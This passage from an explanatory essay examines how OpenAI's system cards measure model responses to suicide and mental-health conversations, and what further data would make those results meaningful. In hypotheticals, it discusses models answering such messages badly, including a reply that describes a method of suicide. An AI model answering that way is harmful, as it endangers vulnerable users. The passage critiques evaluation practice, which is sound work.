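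That second finding is only mildly reassuring, because failures are rare in a trial. Suppose one message in 2,000 concerns suicide and the old model answers 1 percent of those badly. In a trial with a million messages for each model, the old model would give about 5 bad replies. A new model that was twice as bad would give about 10, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Outside readers have drawn similar lessons. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, complains that many measurements are incompatible with those in earlier cards, but welcomes the new attention to ordinary traffic. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the September card, calls every category of the challenging tests except gore saturated. It also notes that the dynamic mental health test measures compliance with OpenAI's policies, which may not be what a reader wants.

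### What a reader would still need

The most useful addition to the 2025 result would be a count of the conversations that went from failing to passing and from passing to failing. The August version failed about 230 and the October version about 90. Those 90 might all be conversations that the August version also failed, or they might all be ones it had handled well. In the second case, the update fixed every known problem but created about 90 new ones, which OpenAI would need to investigate before calling the update an improvement for everyone.

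A reader would also need the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate for each version, measured against clinicians' judgments on the same conversations. The clinicians' separate votes would show how many of the 90 misses they disagreed on.

Finally, the score doesn't show how bad the misses were. Perhaps 85 of the 90 failing replies were kind and sensible but left out a crisis line, and 5 described a method of suicide, or perhaps it was the other way around. OpenAI could publish these counts without releasing any conversations.
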